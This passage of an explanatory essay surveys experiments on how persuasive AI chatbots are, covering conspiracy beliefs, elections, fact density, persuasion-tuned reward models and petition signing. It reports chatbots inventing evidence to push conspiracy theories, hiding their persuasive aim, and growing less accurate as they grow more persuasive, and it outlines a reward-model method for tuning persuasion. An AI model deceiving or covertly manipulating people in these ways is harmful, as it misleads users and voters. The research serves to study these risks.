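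A personal AI adviser must also disagree with its user when the user is wrong. In the conspiracy trials, researchers had instructed the AI to challenge participants, or at least to supply relevant facts and counterarguments. A commercial assistant trained on customers' ratings may do neither, which is why Barnes expected assistants to flatter people's existing views. The optimistic case depends on companies resisting that pressure, or on users valuing an assistant that corrects them.

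### When the AI argues for the falsehood

The most serious objection is that an AI able to talk people out of a conspiracy theory may be equally able to talk them into one. Optimists could reply that true claims usually have better evidence behind them, so if people respond to good evidence, AI should be more persuasive when it is right. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, using four experiments with 3,996 Americans.

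Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and a chatbot argued either for it or against it. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against. GPT-4o with its safeguards in place had similar effects, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9. One participant's confidence that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour rose from 49% to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence.

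People did not seem to notice that they were being misled. In the first experiment, they rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger, said it gave them more new information, and gained more trust in AI. This may be partly because it agreed with something they already half believed. However, large shifts were more common toward the truth, with 16% of participants moving 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it.

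For the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. It reduced belief about as much as before when arguing against a theory, but the increase in belief when it argued for one dropped to 4.6 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote the theory, it did not, and often argued against the theory once it began listing accurate facts. But it could still mislead with true statements, which fact-checking each sentence would not catch. For example, a chatbot might correctly say that the CIA once ran secret drug experiments on unwitting people, and leave the user to conclude that a present-day rumour is probably true as well.

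The fourth experiment compared models from four companies. The researchers told each model to promote the participant's theory and allowed it to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it promoted the theory | Its claims that were false | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 41% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 89% | +16.1 |
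| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 4% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory despite its instructions, so people left believing it less. Of the three models that complied, Claude persuaded people most and made the smallest share of false claims, which again suggests that persuasion does not require outright lying. Companies have since replaced all four models, so the results are weak evidence about their successors. The results still show that a developer can build a capable chatbot that mostly refuses to argue for such a theory, and that in early 2026 most leading developers had not. The benefit that optimists describe therefore depends on the choices of whoever trains and instructs the model.

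The same experiment gives optimists some support when it comes to what people share with others. Participants wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who would publish a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI had argued for it, the largest increase for any model was about 9 points, and even that was not clearly distinguishable from chance. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they privately believe. The experiment measured intentions to share rather than actual sharing, because the researchers could not ethically encourage anyone to publish false claims.

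False beliefs planted in this way were also easy to remove. In the first experiment, an AI told participants in a second conversation that the chatbot had misled them, and went through the chatbot's false claims. Belief fell by 19.2 points, ending lower than before the experiment. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft finished at 10%. But the researchers knew exactly what the chatbot had said and corrected it within minutes, whereas someone misled at home might never find out.

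## The case that their effect will be small

In almost all the trials described so far, researchers paid people to discuss a chosen subject with a chatbot. Sceptics doubt that such conversations will happen often enough in ordinary life, or change firmly held views enough, to justify the fears or the hopes. The fears are common. *Don't Panic (Yet)*, an essay by Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, cites a large survey in which 79% of AI researchers were significantly or extremely concerned about the manipulation of public opinion.

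Simon, who studies AI and news at the University of Oxford, gives a current version of the sceptical view in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (Simon, 2026), a September article in the online AI publication Transformer. He accepts that chatbots change minds in experiments, but he calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He argues that a persuader must first get someone's attention, and that changing a view the person already holds is even harder. Simon expects these obstacles to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, whether its purpose is good or bad. Much of the research behind this view predates chatbots and concerns elections.

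### Receiving a message and accepting it

In *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992), the political scientist John Zaller divided persuasion into two steps. A person must first receive a message, by coming across it and taking it in, and then accept it. The chance that the message changes her mind is the chance that she receives it multiplied by the chance that she accepts it once she has received it.

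In politics the two chances tend to pull in opposite directions. People who follow the news closely receive most messages, but they have usually picked a side and can recognise an argument from the other one. People with little interest in politics have fewer counterarguments ready, but they rarely hear the message at all. Some invented figures show the result:

| | Chance of receiving the message | Chance of accepting it once received | Chance of a changed mind |
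|---|---|---|---|
| Follows politics closely | 90% | 2% | 1.8% |
| Follows it now and then | 50% | 10% | 5% |
| Avoids it | 5% | 30% | 1.5% |

Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, applied Zaller's model to chatbots. They first measured acceptance by having 5,198 Americans talk to a chatbot, watch a three-minute video of a teacher, or watch an unrelated video. Both the chatbot and the teacher argued that undocumented immigrants should pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Each raised support by about 13 percentage points immediately, and the effect had fallen to about 5 points five weeks later.

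Chen and colleagues then looked for people who would talk to a chatbot outside a survey, advertising on Meta's platforms and offering $1 for a conversation. Of the 8,253 people who saw the advertisement, 73, or fewer than 1%, wrote at least two messages to the chatbot. They estimate that the same offer would win about 57,000 votes if half of all American adults saw it.

Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 by chatbot and $100 by video advertisement. But they assumed that the chatbot would work as well in real life as in the experiment, and that the advertisement would work only 1% as well. That 1% was the lowest answer from the 12 experts they consulted. The median answer was 14%, which would cut the cost of persuading a voter by advertisement to about $7.

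The same difficulty of reaching people applies to the benefits that optimists expect. People who firmly believe a conspiracy theory have little reason to seek out a chatbot that will argue against it, so those who most need correcting may be the least likely to use one.

A trusted assistant would remove part of this obstacle. The baker already uses a chatbot for her invoices, so nobody has to pay her to open it, and Chen and colleagues think chatbots will very likely become more persuasive as users come to trust them. But people who use a chatbot every day may not discuss politics with it. In a May 2026 poll, only 15% of registered voters planned to ask chatbots for political information (Caucus AI, *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 2026). Velez and colleagues told a chatbot to slip arguments about one policy into ordinary chats for eight weeks, but the policy never came up for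 40% of its users.

The attention argument therefore holds in a weaker form, but Zaller's model also shows how it could fail. People who avoid politics still ask chatbots about rent, recipes and sick children. If an assistant could raise their chance of receiving a message from 5% to 50% without making them more resistant, their chance of changing their minds (the last row of the table) would rise from 1.5% to 15%, making them the easiest group to persuade.

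### What election campaigns have achieved

Campaigns have spent heavily on persuasion for decades, and researchers have tested many of their methods with real voters. *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (Kalla and Broockman, 2017) combines 40 earlier field experiments on letters, phone calls, doorstep visits and advertisements, and adds nine new ones. The table gives averages from the earlier experiments, with the range of values that fit the data.

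| Contact from a campaign | Average effect on vote choice (percentage points) | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| General election, last two months | 0.1 | −0.3 to 0.6 |
| General election, earlier, measured immediately | 2.1 | −0.2 to 4.5 |
| General election, earlier, measured later | −0.6 | −2.5 to 1.4 |
| Vote on a policy proposal | 3.2 | 1.4 to 5.0 |

One research team's best guess is that campaign contact in the last two months of a general election persuades one voter in 800. The most optimistic reading of the evidence is one in 175.

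The nine new experiments are especially relevant to chatbots because they tested conversations. Canvassers from the organisation Working America asked voters which issue mattered most to them, then described the candidates' records on that issue. The voters clearly received the message, because the canvassers delivered it in person, but the average effect on vote choice was still zero.

Kalla and Broockman's explanation is that close to a general election, the news has already given voters most of the information they care to keep, and most of them choose by party label. A vote on a single policy usually has no party label, which leaves more room for persuasion. The baker's referendum on the charge for drivers is one such vote.

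Studies of political advertising have also found small effects. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020), in *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, ran 59 experiments with 34,000 Americans during the 2016 presidential campaign. Each week, they randomly assigned people to watch either new campaign advertisements or a car insurance advertisement. Across 49 political advertisements, the average effect on candidate favourability was 0.05 points on a five-point scale. Vote choice shifted by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) also found only a small effect on actual vote share in a field test of digital advertisements.

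Coppock and colleagues found little sign that the average effect hid large effects in opposite directions. Attacks and positive messages worked about equally well, and Democrats, Republicans and independents responded by similar amounts. If everyone responds to a message in much the same way, a campaign gains little by choosing the right message for each person. However, these comparisons covered broad groups, such as party supporters. They did not test replies to one person's own reasons, like those the chatbots gave in the conspiracy trials.

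How far this evidence applies to a trusted assistant depends on what the assistant does. If it acts like a canvasser and praises a candidate in October, the voter still has her party loyalty, and the argument for a small effect still applies. But Kalla and Broockman explicitly exclude the effects of news coverage, and an assistant that a voter uses for news could shape what she knows about the candidates months before a canvasser arrives. None of the 49 experiments tested a messenger that voters had relied on for a year.

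Campaigns can also learn whom to contact. Kalla and Broockman's *What Campaigns Need to Know about the Difficulty of Persuading* (2017) describes how Working America ran early experiments to find persuadable groups of voters. In one state, using the results to choose whom to visit produced 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than relying on polls and experience. A canvassing organisation needs months to run such experiments, whereas a company with millions of users could run them continuously.

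Even a very small effect can change who wins. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes out of about six million. One in 800 of those voters would have been 7,500 people. Coppock said in Yale University's *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that effects as small as the ones he measured could decide a close election. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) add that testing advertisements in experiments mainly helps campaigns with enough money to run the most effective ones widely. A small effect would not decide most elections, but it may decide the closest ones, and it would be hard to tell afterwards that it had.

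### Wariness of untrusted sources

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier argues in *Not Born Yesterday* that evolution did not make people gullible. Listeners who believed everything they heard would have lost out to liars, and communication would have stopped benefiting them. People therefore developed ways to screen what others tell them, such as comparing a claim with what they already believe, weighing the reasons for it, and remembering who has been competent and honest before. In an earlier article, *AI is persuasive, but that's not the real problem for democracy*, Simon similarly expects people to discount chatbots they distrust, as they already discount politicians and newspapers they dislike.

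In experiments, people show little sign of being especially wary of AI. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026), in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, showed 1,601 Americans an AI-written message about a public policy and randomly varied what they said about its author. The messages shifted views by almost 10 percentage points whether the label named an AI or a human expert. Most participants believed the label (Hedrih 2026, *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages doesn’t stop people from believing*). Chen and colleagues likewise found no difference between a chatbot that said it was an AI and one that said it was a person.

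People may even resist persuasion less when they think they are talking to an AI. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. A language model wrote all the replies, but the researchers told some participants that they were talking to another person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people in pilot studies had said that an AI's position was fixed, so participants apparently saw little point in trying to change it. Esposito and his co-writers objected that a chatbot cannot really change its position, but Tomaino's results suggest that believing this makes people easier to persuade.

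Mercier's theory is consistent with some of this, because a good argument should persuade a careful listener whoever wrote it. But invented evidence also persuaded people in the experiments where chatbots promoted conspiracy theories. Checking a claim against existing beliefs works only if the listener knows enough about the subject.

This is the sceptics' weakest argument if people come to trust one assistant. Remembering who has been reliable protects the baker from strangers, but the same habit would lead her to trust the dependable assistant that Barnes describes in *Risks from AI persuasion*. Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues (2026) followed 770 people who talked to one of four leading models about subjects such as climate change. In *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues*, they conclude that the models persuaded only susceptible people, through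 trust in AI and emotional appeals. That limit supports the sceptics, but trust may spread as assistants improve.

Wariness can also do harm. Simon thinks the greater danger to democracy may be a loss of trust in institutions that use AI carelessly. If people believe that politicians are using AI to rig elections, they may stop accepting the results, even if this is rare.

### Persuaders on both sides

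Suppose one chatbot raises support for the charge by 6 points and a rival lowers it by 6. If everyone in the town talks to both, the result of the referendum will be the same even if each chatbot is very persuasive. Kalla and Broockman cite research that supports a version of this idea. Emphasising one side of an issue can shift people's opinions, but the effect shrinks, and often disappears, when they also hear the other side.

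Field experiments support the claim that campaign messages are weak. Researchers randomly chose which voters a campaign would contact, and near general elections those voters did not differ from the control group. The opposing campaign did not know who had been chosen, so it could not have cancelled the message's effect by aiming its reply at them alone. The experiments therefore do not show that rival efforts cancel out, although sceptics sometimes read the history of campaigns as proof that they do. Separate evidence is needed to tell whether strong messages would cancel out.

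Two persuaders cancel out only if they are similarly skilled and reach the same people. Television comes close to meeting the second condition because rival candidates can buy time on the same channel, but someone who relies on one assistant may never hear from a competing one. If the baker's assistant lowers her support for the charge from 50 to 40 while the cyclist's raises his from 50 to 60, the town's average stays at 50, but the two neighbours are now 20 points apart. A poll that reported only the average would show no effect.

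Competition between equally matched sides could do damage even if neither gained. In *Language models are persuasive*, Tom Stafford describes a pessimistic possibility in which, because AI relies on facts to persuade, each side looks for facts that suit it, invents them when it finds none, and then tries to control the institutions that produce them. Stafford adds that this already seems to happen without AI.

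Competing attempts at persuasion are least likely to cancel out where a government controls the technology, because citizens might have no rival assistant to consult. In *Easy to Produce, Hard to Persuade* (2026), Brendan Nyhan, Jennifer Pan and colleagues share most of the sceptics' expectations. They think most people will go on consuming little political news, and that lasting, large-scale changes in public opinion will remain difficult to produce. But they also expect AI to help groups with few resources produce political material, and they warn that states which control AI development may build their preferred account of events into the models.

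## How far one conversation moves people, and what moves them

Sceptics doubt that many people will talk to a persuasive chatbot about politics. Researchers can leave that question open and pay people to have the conversation, which shows how far a chatbot could move people if it had their attention.

The largest experiments of this kind took place in Britain between December 2024 and May 2025. For *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people, some of whom took part more than once. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100, then discussed it with one of 19 language models that had been told to persuade them. The 707 positions covered subjects from healthcare to national security and were politically balanced. People could stop after two turns without losing their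 pay, but the average conversation lasted seven turns and nine minutes. On average, opinions moved 9.4 points further towards the model's side than in a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

### Compared with a text and an advertisement

Some participants read a 200-word argument written by a model instead of talking to it. GPT-4.5's text moved readers by 6.9 points, and a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved people 3.6 points further, a gain of 52%. For GPT-4o the gain was 41%. Optimists and pessimists both claim that a chatbot can persuade in ways a leaflet cannot, and these figures support that claim. But a nine-minute conversation contains far more material than 200 words, so part of the gain may come from length. In the conspiracy trials, a single message that answered a believer's own reasons had about four-fifths of the effect of a full conversation.

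A month after the conversations with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of their effect remained. In the original conspiracy trial, the effect did not fade significantly over two months. If that difference is real, it favours the optimists, because it would mean that corrections of false beliefs last longer than ordinary political persuasion. But the comparison is loose, because the two studies used different questions and different people.

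Sceptics rely heavily on the weak record of campaign advertising, and Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, compared chatbots with advertisements directly. In August 2025, nearly 13,000 Americans took part in an experiment on two policies. On one of them, lower state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, chatbot conversations raised the share of supporters by 20.3 percentage points, while a video of an advocate, lasting up to a minute, raised it by 13.5. The same team's earlier trial had found no difference between a chatbot and a video, so newer models seem to have become more persuasive than video.

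The second policy was a higher minimum wage, which the chatbots argued against, raising the share of opponents by 13.6 points. A technical fault left the matching advertisement blank, so the researchers estimated its effect at 5.9 points by taking the result from their earlier trial and adjusting for differences between the two groups of participants. The minimum-wage comparison is therefore weaker evidence. For both policies, the chatbot also had several times as long as the advertisement to make its case. A campaign that could hold someone's attention for seven or eight minutes might show several advertisements, and the experiment did not test their combined effect.

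In November 2025 the researchers ran a second experiment, with 6,157 people and newer models, in which every chatbot argued against what the participant already thought. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8. All four moved people further when they argued for the policies than when they argued against them, by 26.2 points compared with 11.8 in Claude's case. Models might be better at making the liberal case. Different people heard each side, though, so the gap could also arise because the conservatives who answer online surveys are easier to persuade than the liberals who do.

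### Compared across elections

Changing someone's vote should be harder than changing their view of a policy, if Kalla and Broockman are right about party loyalty and how much voters have already heard. *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested whether chatbots face the same limits by having them talk with voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, and before a Massachusetts referendum on legalising psychedelic drugs.

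In the national elections, the researchers randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that supported one leading candidate or the other. Each gap in the table is the difference between these two groups, so it combines the effects of both chatbots. If the two were equally persuasive, each would account for about half the gap. In Canada and Poland, the researchers also instructed some chatbots to avoid facts and evidence.

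| Vote | Gap between the two groups (points out of 100) | Gap when the chatbots avoided facts |
|---|---|---|
| American president, 2024 | 2.9 | Not tested |
| Canadian federal election, 2025 | 10.0 | 4.2 |
| Polish president, 2025 | 9.9 | 2.2 |
| Massachusetts referendum, people without a strong view | 22.7 | Not tested |

The results in the table broadly fit Kalla and Broockman's explanation. Americans had been hearing about Donald Trump for years, while few Massachusetts voters probably knew much about the regulation of psychedelic drugs. The referendum figure comes from only 193 people, so the true gap could be several points larger or smaller. Strong opponents of legalisation also moved, by almost 15 points compared with a control group.

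The Canadian result is harder for sceptics to explain, because those conversations took place in the week before the election, when campaign contact usually has the least effect. Even the small American effect was roughly four times that of advertisements measured in 2016 and 2020, according to Science in Poland, a news service. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that about a third of the effect remained after a month. Still, the canvassing experiments measured what voters did or said after ordinary contact with a campaign, while Lin and colleagues mostly measured opinions at the end of a survey.

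Americans who had talked to the pro-Harris chatbot were 3.1 percentage points more likely than those who had talked to the pro-Trump one to say they would vote for Kamala Harris if the election were that day. In Canada, the gap between the two chatbot groups was 8.4 points in support for the Liberal leader Mark Carney and 9.8 points in support for the Conservative Pierre Poilievre.

The chatbots changed candidate preferences mainly among people who had initially favoured the other candidate. Science in Poland reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her. AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion* raises the possibility that such voters know little about the opposing candidate. Someone who has heard about Harris mostly from her opponents has more to learn from a chatbot that supports her. An optimist could welcome this as voters hearing the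 other side, but a pessimist would reply that voters who know little about a candidate can't tell whether the chatbot is describing that candidate fairly.

People in these trials knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia notes, and it persuaded them anyway. A more specific warning gives some protection. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026) reports an experiment in which 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held. A short message saying that the model was biased against their party reduced its persuasive effect by 28%. Pessimists will worry that most of the effect remained. The result is also a problem for optimists, because ChatGPT was correcting errors, and so a politician who attacks an accurate chatbot as biased can make it somewhat less useful to their own supporters.

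### Facts and the speed of delivering them

Hackenburg and colleagues randomly gave the models one of eight instructions, and the most persuasive was to supply plenty of facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, 27% more than the 8.3 points when the model was told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral reframing, in which the model tied its position to the person's values, did significantly worse than that basic instruction, and so did deep canvassing. Many psychologists and campaigners would expect the opposite, that a good persuader appeals to a person's values or tells a moving story. Human canvassers have had lasting success with deep canvassing, so the AI versions may have done worse because people find a program's sympathy less convincing.

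The researchers counted the checkable factual claims in each conversation, a measure they call information density. Instructions that produced more claims also produced more persuasion, and each extra claim corresponded to about 0.3 points. Differences in information density accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion across all the versions they tested, and 75% among the models that companies had trained themselves. This alone does not prove that the claims persuaded people, because although the researchers assigned the instructions at random, an instruction to use facts might also change a model's tone or confidence.

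The elections provide a more direct test. As the table shows, the gap fell by more than half in Canada and by more than three-quarters in Poland when the chatbots had to avoid facts. Chen and colleagues object that banning facts may make a model worse at conversation in general, so the drop could exaggerate how much facts matter.

Contests between AI and skilled people suggest why facts might favour a machine. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, analysed 18,978 conversations in which the persuader was either an AI or a human. The humans included ordinary people, winners of an online persuasion tournament, professional canvassers and debaters from world championships. The experts chose their own subjects, did research in advance, practised for hours and competed for bonuses of £1,000. The AI still moved people about 5 points more than the elite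 debaters and canvassers did, according to Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*

The researchers then gave the experts a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at important moments. The experts still lost, but when the AI had to reply at human speed and with messages of human length, the coached experts did as well as it did. The AI's advantage therefore seems to come more from how much relevant material it can produce in a few minutes than from any special insight into people. In this respect, the systems in these trials differed from the future AI that Barnes compared to a charismatic spouse.

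Contrary to the other findings, Chen and colleagues found no overall benefit when they gave newer models the same instruction to use facts. The table shows how many percentage points each model in the November experiment added to the share of people on its side.

| Model | Told only to persuade | Told to use facts and evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 |
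| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 |

These figures have wide margins of error, but GPT-4.1, an earlier OpenAI model, also persuaded less when told to use facts in the August experiment. To look for an explanation, the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies, and a research assistant checked a sample of the ratings. Heavier use of named sources and numbers was not clearly linked to how far people moved. Calls to action, such as suggesting that someone contact a state representative, were associated with the largest shifts, and GPT-5 used them most when it was not told to focus on facts. Open argument and rebuttal were associated with smaller shifts.

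Cause and effect may be reversed in those links. A chatbot is more likely to suggest contacting a representative once the person has begun to agree, and more likely to rebut someone who is resisting. The experiments could also be compatible. A current model already uses many facts when told only to persuade, so banning facts removes something important, while demanding more may crowd out the other things the model does well. If so, chatbots need facts to persuade, but the best number varies by model.

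The role of facts gives the optimists some support, because it suggests that people respond to reasons. Vargiu and Nai draw the hopeful lesson that civility and evidence still count in politics. Factual claims are also easier to check than appeals to loyalty or fear, but a large number of them is hard to check. If a chatbot gives the baker twenty figures about traffic and trade in nine minutes, she might look up one or two. She will have to take the rest on trust, and the number of figures may itself add to her confidence.

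### Training a model to persuade

Training a model with more computing power makes it more persuasive, but post-training seems to matter more. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that each tenfold increase in computing power adds about 1.6 points to a model's effect, so a hundredfold increase would add about 3.2. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and thought to be the same size but with different post-training, differed by 3.5 points. This is some evidence against pessimists' fear that persuasive power will go to whoever owns the most advanced AI.

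OpenAI had not released the later version as a tool of persuasion, as far as anyone outside the company could tell. The researchers also tried post-training designed for that purpose, in two ways. The first was to train models to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive earlier conversations, which made no significant difference. The second worked as follows:

1. The researchers gathered 56,283 conversations along with the change in each person's opinion.
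2. They trained a separate model, called a reward model, to predict from the conversation so far how much a given reply would help to change the person's mind.
3. At each turn of a new conversation, the chatbot drafted at least 12 possible replies.
4. The reward model scored the drafts, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

Using a reward model to choose among drafts added 2.3 points to an average effect of 7.3 for open models, which anyone can download and modify. It made a small model that can run on a laptop at least as persuasive as the earlier version of GPT-4o. The companies' own models gained only about 0.6 points, perhaps because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

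The result supports Barnes's prediction that persuasion would be easy to reward. She imagined training on 30 million conversations, but this experiment got a measurable result from fewer than 60,000. So a modest extremist group could probably afford the method, and the safeguards on commercial chatbots would not stop it. The gain was only a couple of points, however, which is nothing like the runaway persuasive power that some pessimists expect. Training on 30 million conversations might achieve more. The researchers also consider their result a lower limit, because the reward model could choose only among replies written under the same instruction.

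### Why accuracy falls as persuasion rises

Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI with web search to check 466,769 claims that models made in these experiments, and it judged 81% of them accurate. They had first confirmed that its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers. But the changes that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate. When the later version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Its post-training had already made it about 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the earlier version.

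The researchers also estimated the effect of an AI that combined the most effective model, instruction and training with personal information about the user. It would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.1 points if they had started out disagreeing. The personal information contributed little to this effect.

| | Average conversation | Most persuasive combination |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (points) | 9.4 | 15.9 |
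| Factual claims per conversation | 5.6 | 22.5 |
| Share of claims that were inaccurate | 16% | About 30% |

Multiplying the last two rows gives roughly one inaccurate claim in an average conversation and seven in the most persuasive kind. The number of accurate claims also rises, from about five to sixteen. People in the most persuasive conversations may have learned three times as many true things, but they may also have absorbed seven times as many false ones.

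Falsehoods might make these conversations persuasive, since an invented statistic can be more striking than a real one. Alternatively, inaccuracy could be a by-product of quantity, since a model that has to supply twenty claims instead of four will include some that it is less likely to get right.

Three of the researchers' results suggest that the inaccurate claims were a by-product and didn't themselves make the models more persuasive. When the researchers told a large open model to use fabricated information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Among versions that made the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were no more persuasive than the others. Training models to imitate successful conversations raised their accuracy by 4.9 percentage points without changing how persuasive they were.

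The first result is weak evidence about the effect of lying, because the order to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. The conspiracy experiments also suggest the opposite. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it lost most of its power to promote conspiracy theories. The results probably differ because both sides of a dispute over tax or housing can find plenty of true facts, so a persuader gains little by inventing claims, while someone promoting a false theory soon runs out of facts that support it. If so, requiring accuracy would do little to weaken an honest campaign and would mainly hinder those who argue for falsehoods.

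Commenting on the election trials, Vargiu and Nai report that chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones. This held across countries and models, even though the chatbots were told to stay factual. They suspect that models exploit imbalances in what they have learned. Whatever the cause, conservative voters who asked such a chatbot for the best case for their candidate would get a less reliable answer than liberal voters. They would also have a fair reason to distrust the technology, and DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment suggests that this distrust would make even accurate corrections less effective.

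True statements can mislead, as in the conspiracy experiments. David Rand, a senior researcher on both the British and the election experiments, warns in AIhub's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters in either direction* (2026) that "arguments built on accurate claims can still mislead by omission". A chatbot arguing against the town's charge could tell the baker exactly what she would pay to bring her vans in at noon without mentioning that they enter free before seven.

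### From opinions to actions

A shift in opinion on a scale from 0 to 100 may not lead to action, and elections, donations and protests depend on what people do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) therefore asked people in Britain to sign real petitions on causes including electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs on farms. Participants talked for about seven minutes with a model that tried to persuade them to sign without revealing this aim. A control group talked to an AI about something neutral, such as recycling. Anyone willing to sign then went to a separate website and entered their name and email address, and the researchers counted only those who completed every step.

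In the first experiment, with 8,000 people, the conversation raised the share who signed a petition by 12.8 percentage points. In the second, with 9,950 people and newer models, the increase was 19.7 points. Effects on money were smaller. In the first experiment, people gave 8 pence more of their bonus to the organisation behind the petition. They also made 2.3 more clicks, out of a possible 100, in a task that raised money for it. The effect on clicks was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out the petition on child poverty.

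Taken alone, these results support the pessimists, because a few minutes with a chatbot that hid its purpose led many people to take a public political step. In the contests with human experts, AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm at raising real donations for Save the Children.

The petition experiments also cast doubt on much of the other evidence, because an approach's effect on people's opinions did not predict its effect on whether they signed. The first experiment compared 15 combinations of model and instruction, and those that most increased support for a petition's cause were no better than the rest at gaining signatures. The second experiment compared eight strategies and again found no significant correlation between the two effects.

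There were so few combinations to compare that a moderate correlation could easily have gone undetected. The calculation also compares strategies, not individuals, so it does not show that people sign without caring about the cause. The results for facts are more informative. In both experiments, the strategies that people said taught them the most also changed their opinions the most, with correlations of 0.87 and 0.85. Learning had no such connection with signing. In the second experiment, supplying facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of the eight for gaining signatures, although it still added 16.2 points.

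Helping people plan when and how they would sign added 21.2 points, and leading them through a series of growing commitments added 20.6. A model that could combine all the strategies added the most, 23.7 points. These effects are fairly close together, but the choice of strategy made much more difference to opinions, where some strategies had no significant effect.

Opinions changed mostly among people who had not already supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who had. Political scientists similarly distinguish between persuading opponents and mobilising supporters. There was a hint of mobilisation in the American election trial, where each chatbot made its own candidate's supporters slightly more likely to say they would vote, though many had already put their chances at 100%.

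The finding undermines one reason for optimism about the role of facts in persuasion. A campaign that only wants its supporters to act can use techniques that give them nothing to check, whereas if only information worked, it would have to offer reasons and risk having them checked. Suppose the baker already opposes the charge. A chatbot working for the opposition can help her choose an evening for writing to the council, or remind her that she called the issue important, without citing any statistics. Such help could be entirely welcome, since it turns an opinion she holds into a letter she meant to write. It becomes more troubling when the chatbot conceals its aim, as these chatbots did.

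Signing a petition is quick and free, and the researchers do not know whether the same methods would get people to do something harder, such as getting vaccinated or changing where they get their news. The participants were also paid for their attention. All eight strategies had about the same effect on behaviour, so the researchers suspect that the main obstacle to using AI this way would be getting people to start a conversation.

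## Whether knowing more about a person makes AI more persuasive

In the British experiments by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, conversations with AI moved people by about 9 points, and giving the AI personal information added an average of only 0.43 points. Two widely cited studies appear to show a much larger advantage, but most of the conflict arises because the teams compared personalised AI with different things.

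### Debates in which GPT-4 knew six facts

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) put 900 Americans into ten-minute online debates on questions such as whether students should have to wear school uniforms. Each person faced either another participant or GPT-4. The researchers assigned topics and sides at random, which meant many people argued for something they did not believe. Some opponents, both human and AI, received six facts about the person they were debating: gender, age, ethnicity, education, employment and political affiliation. Participants rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after the debate.

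The baseline was a debate against a human opponent who did not have these facts. The table shows how each of the other kinds of opponent changed the odds that a participant agreed more with the opponent's side after the debate.

| Opponent | Change in odds compared with the baseline | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with the six facts | +81.2% | +26.0% to +160.7% |
| GPT-4 without them | +21.9% | −16.2% to +77.3% |
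| Human with the six facts | −15.7% | −42.2% to +23.0% |

Only a direct comparison of GPT-4 with and without the facts can show whether they helped. GPT-4 clearly beat an ordinary human opponent only when it had the facts, but the ranges for the two conditions overlap widely.

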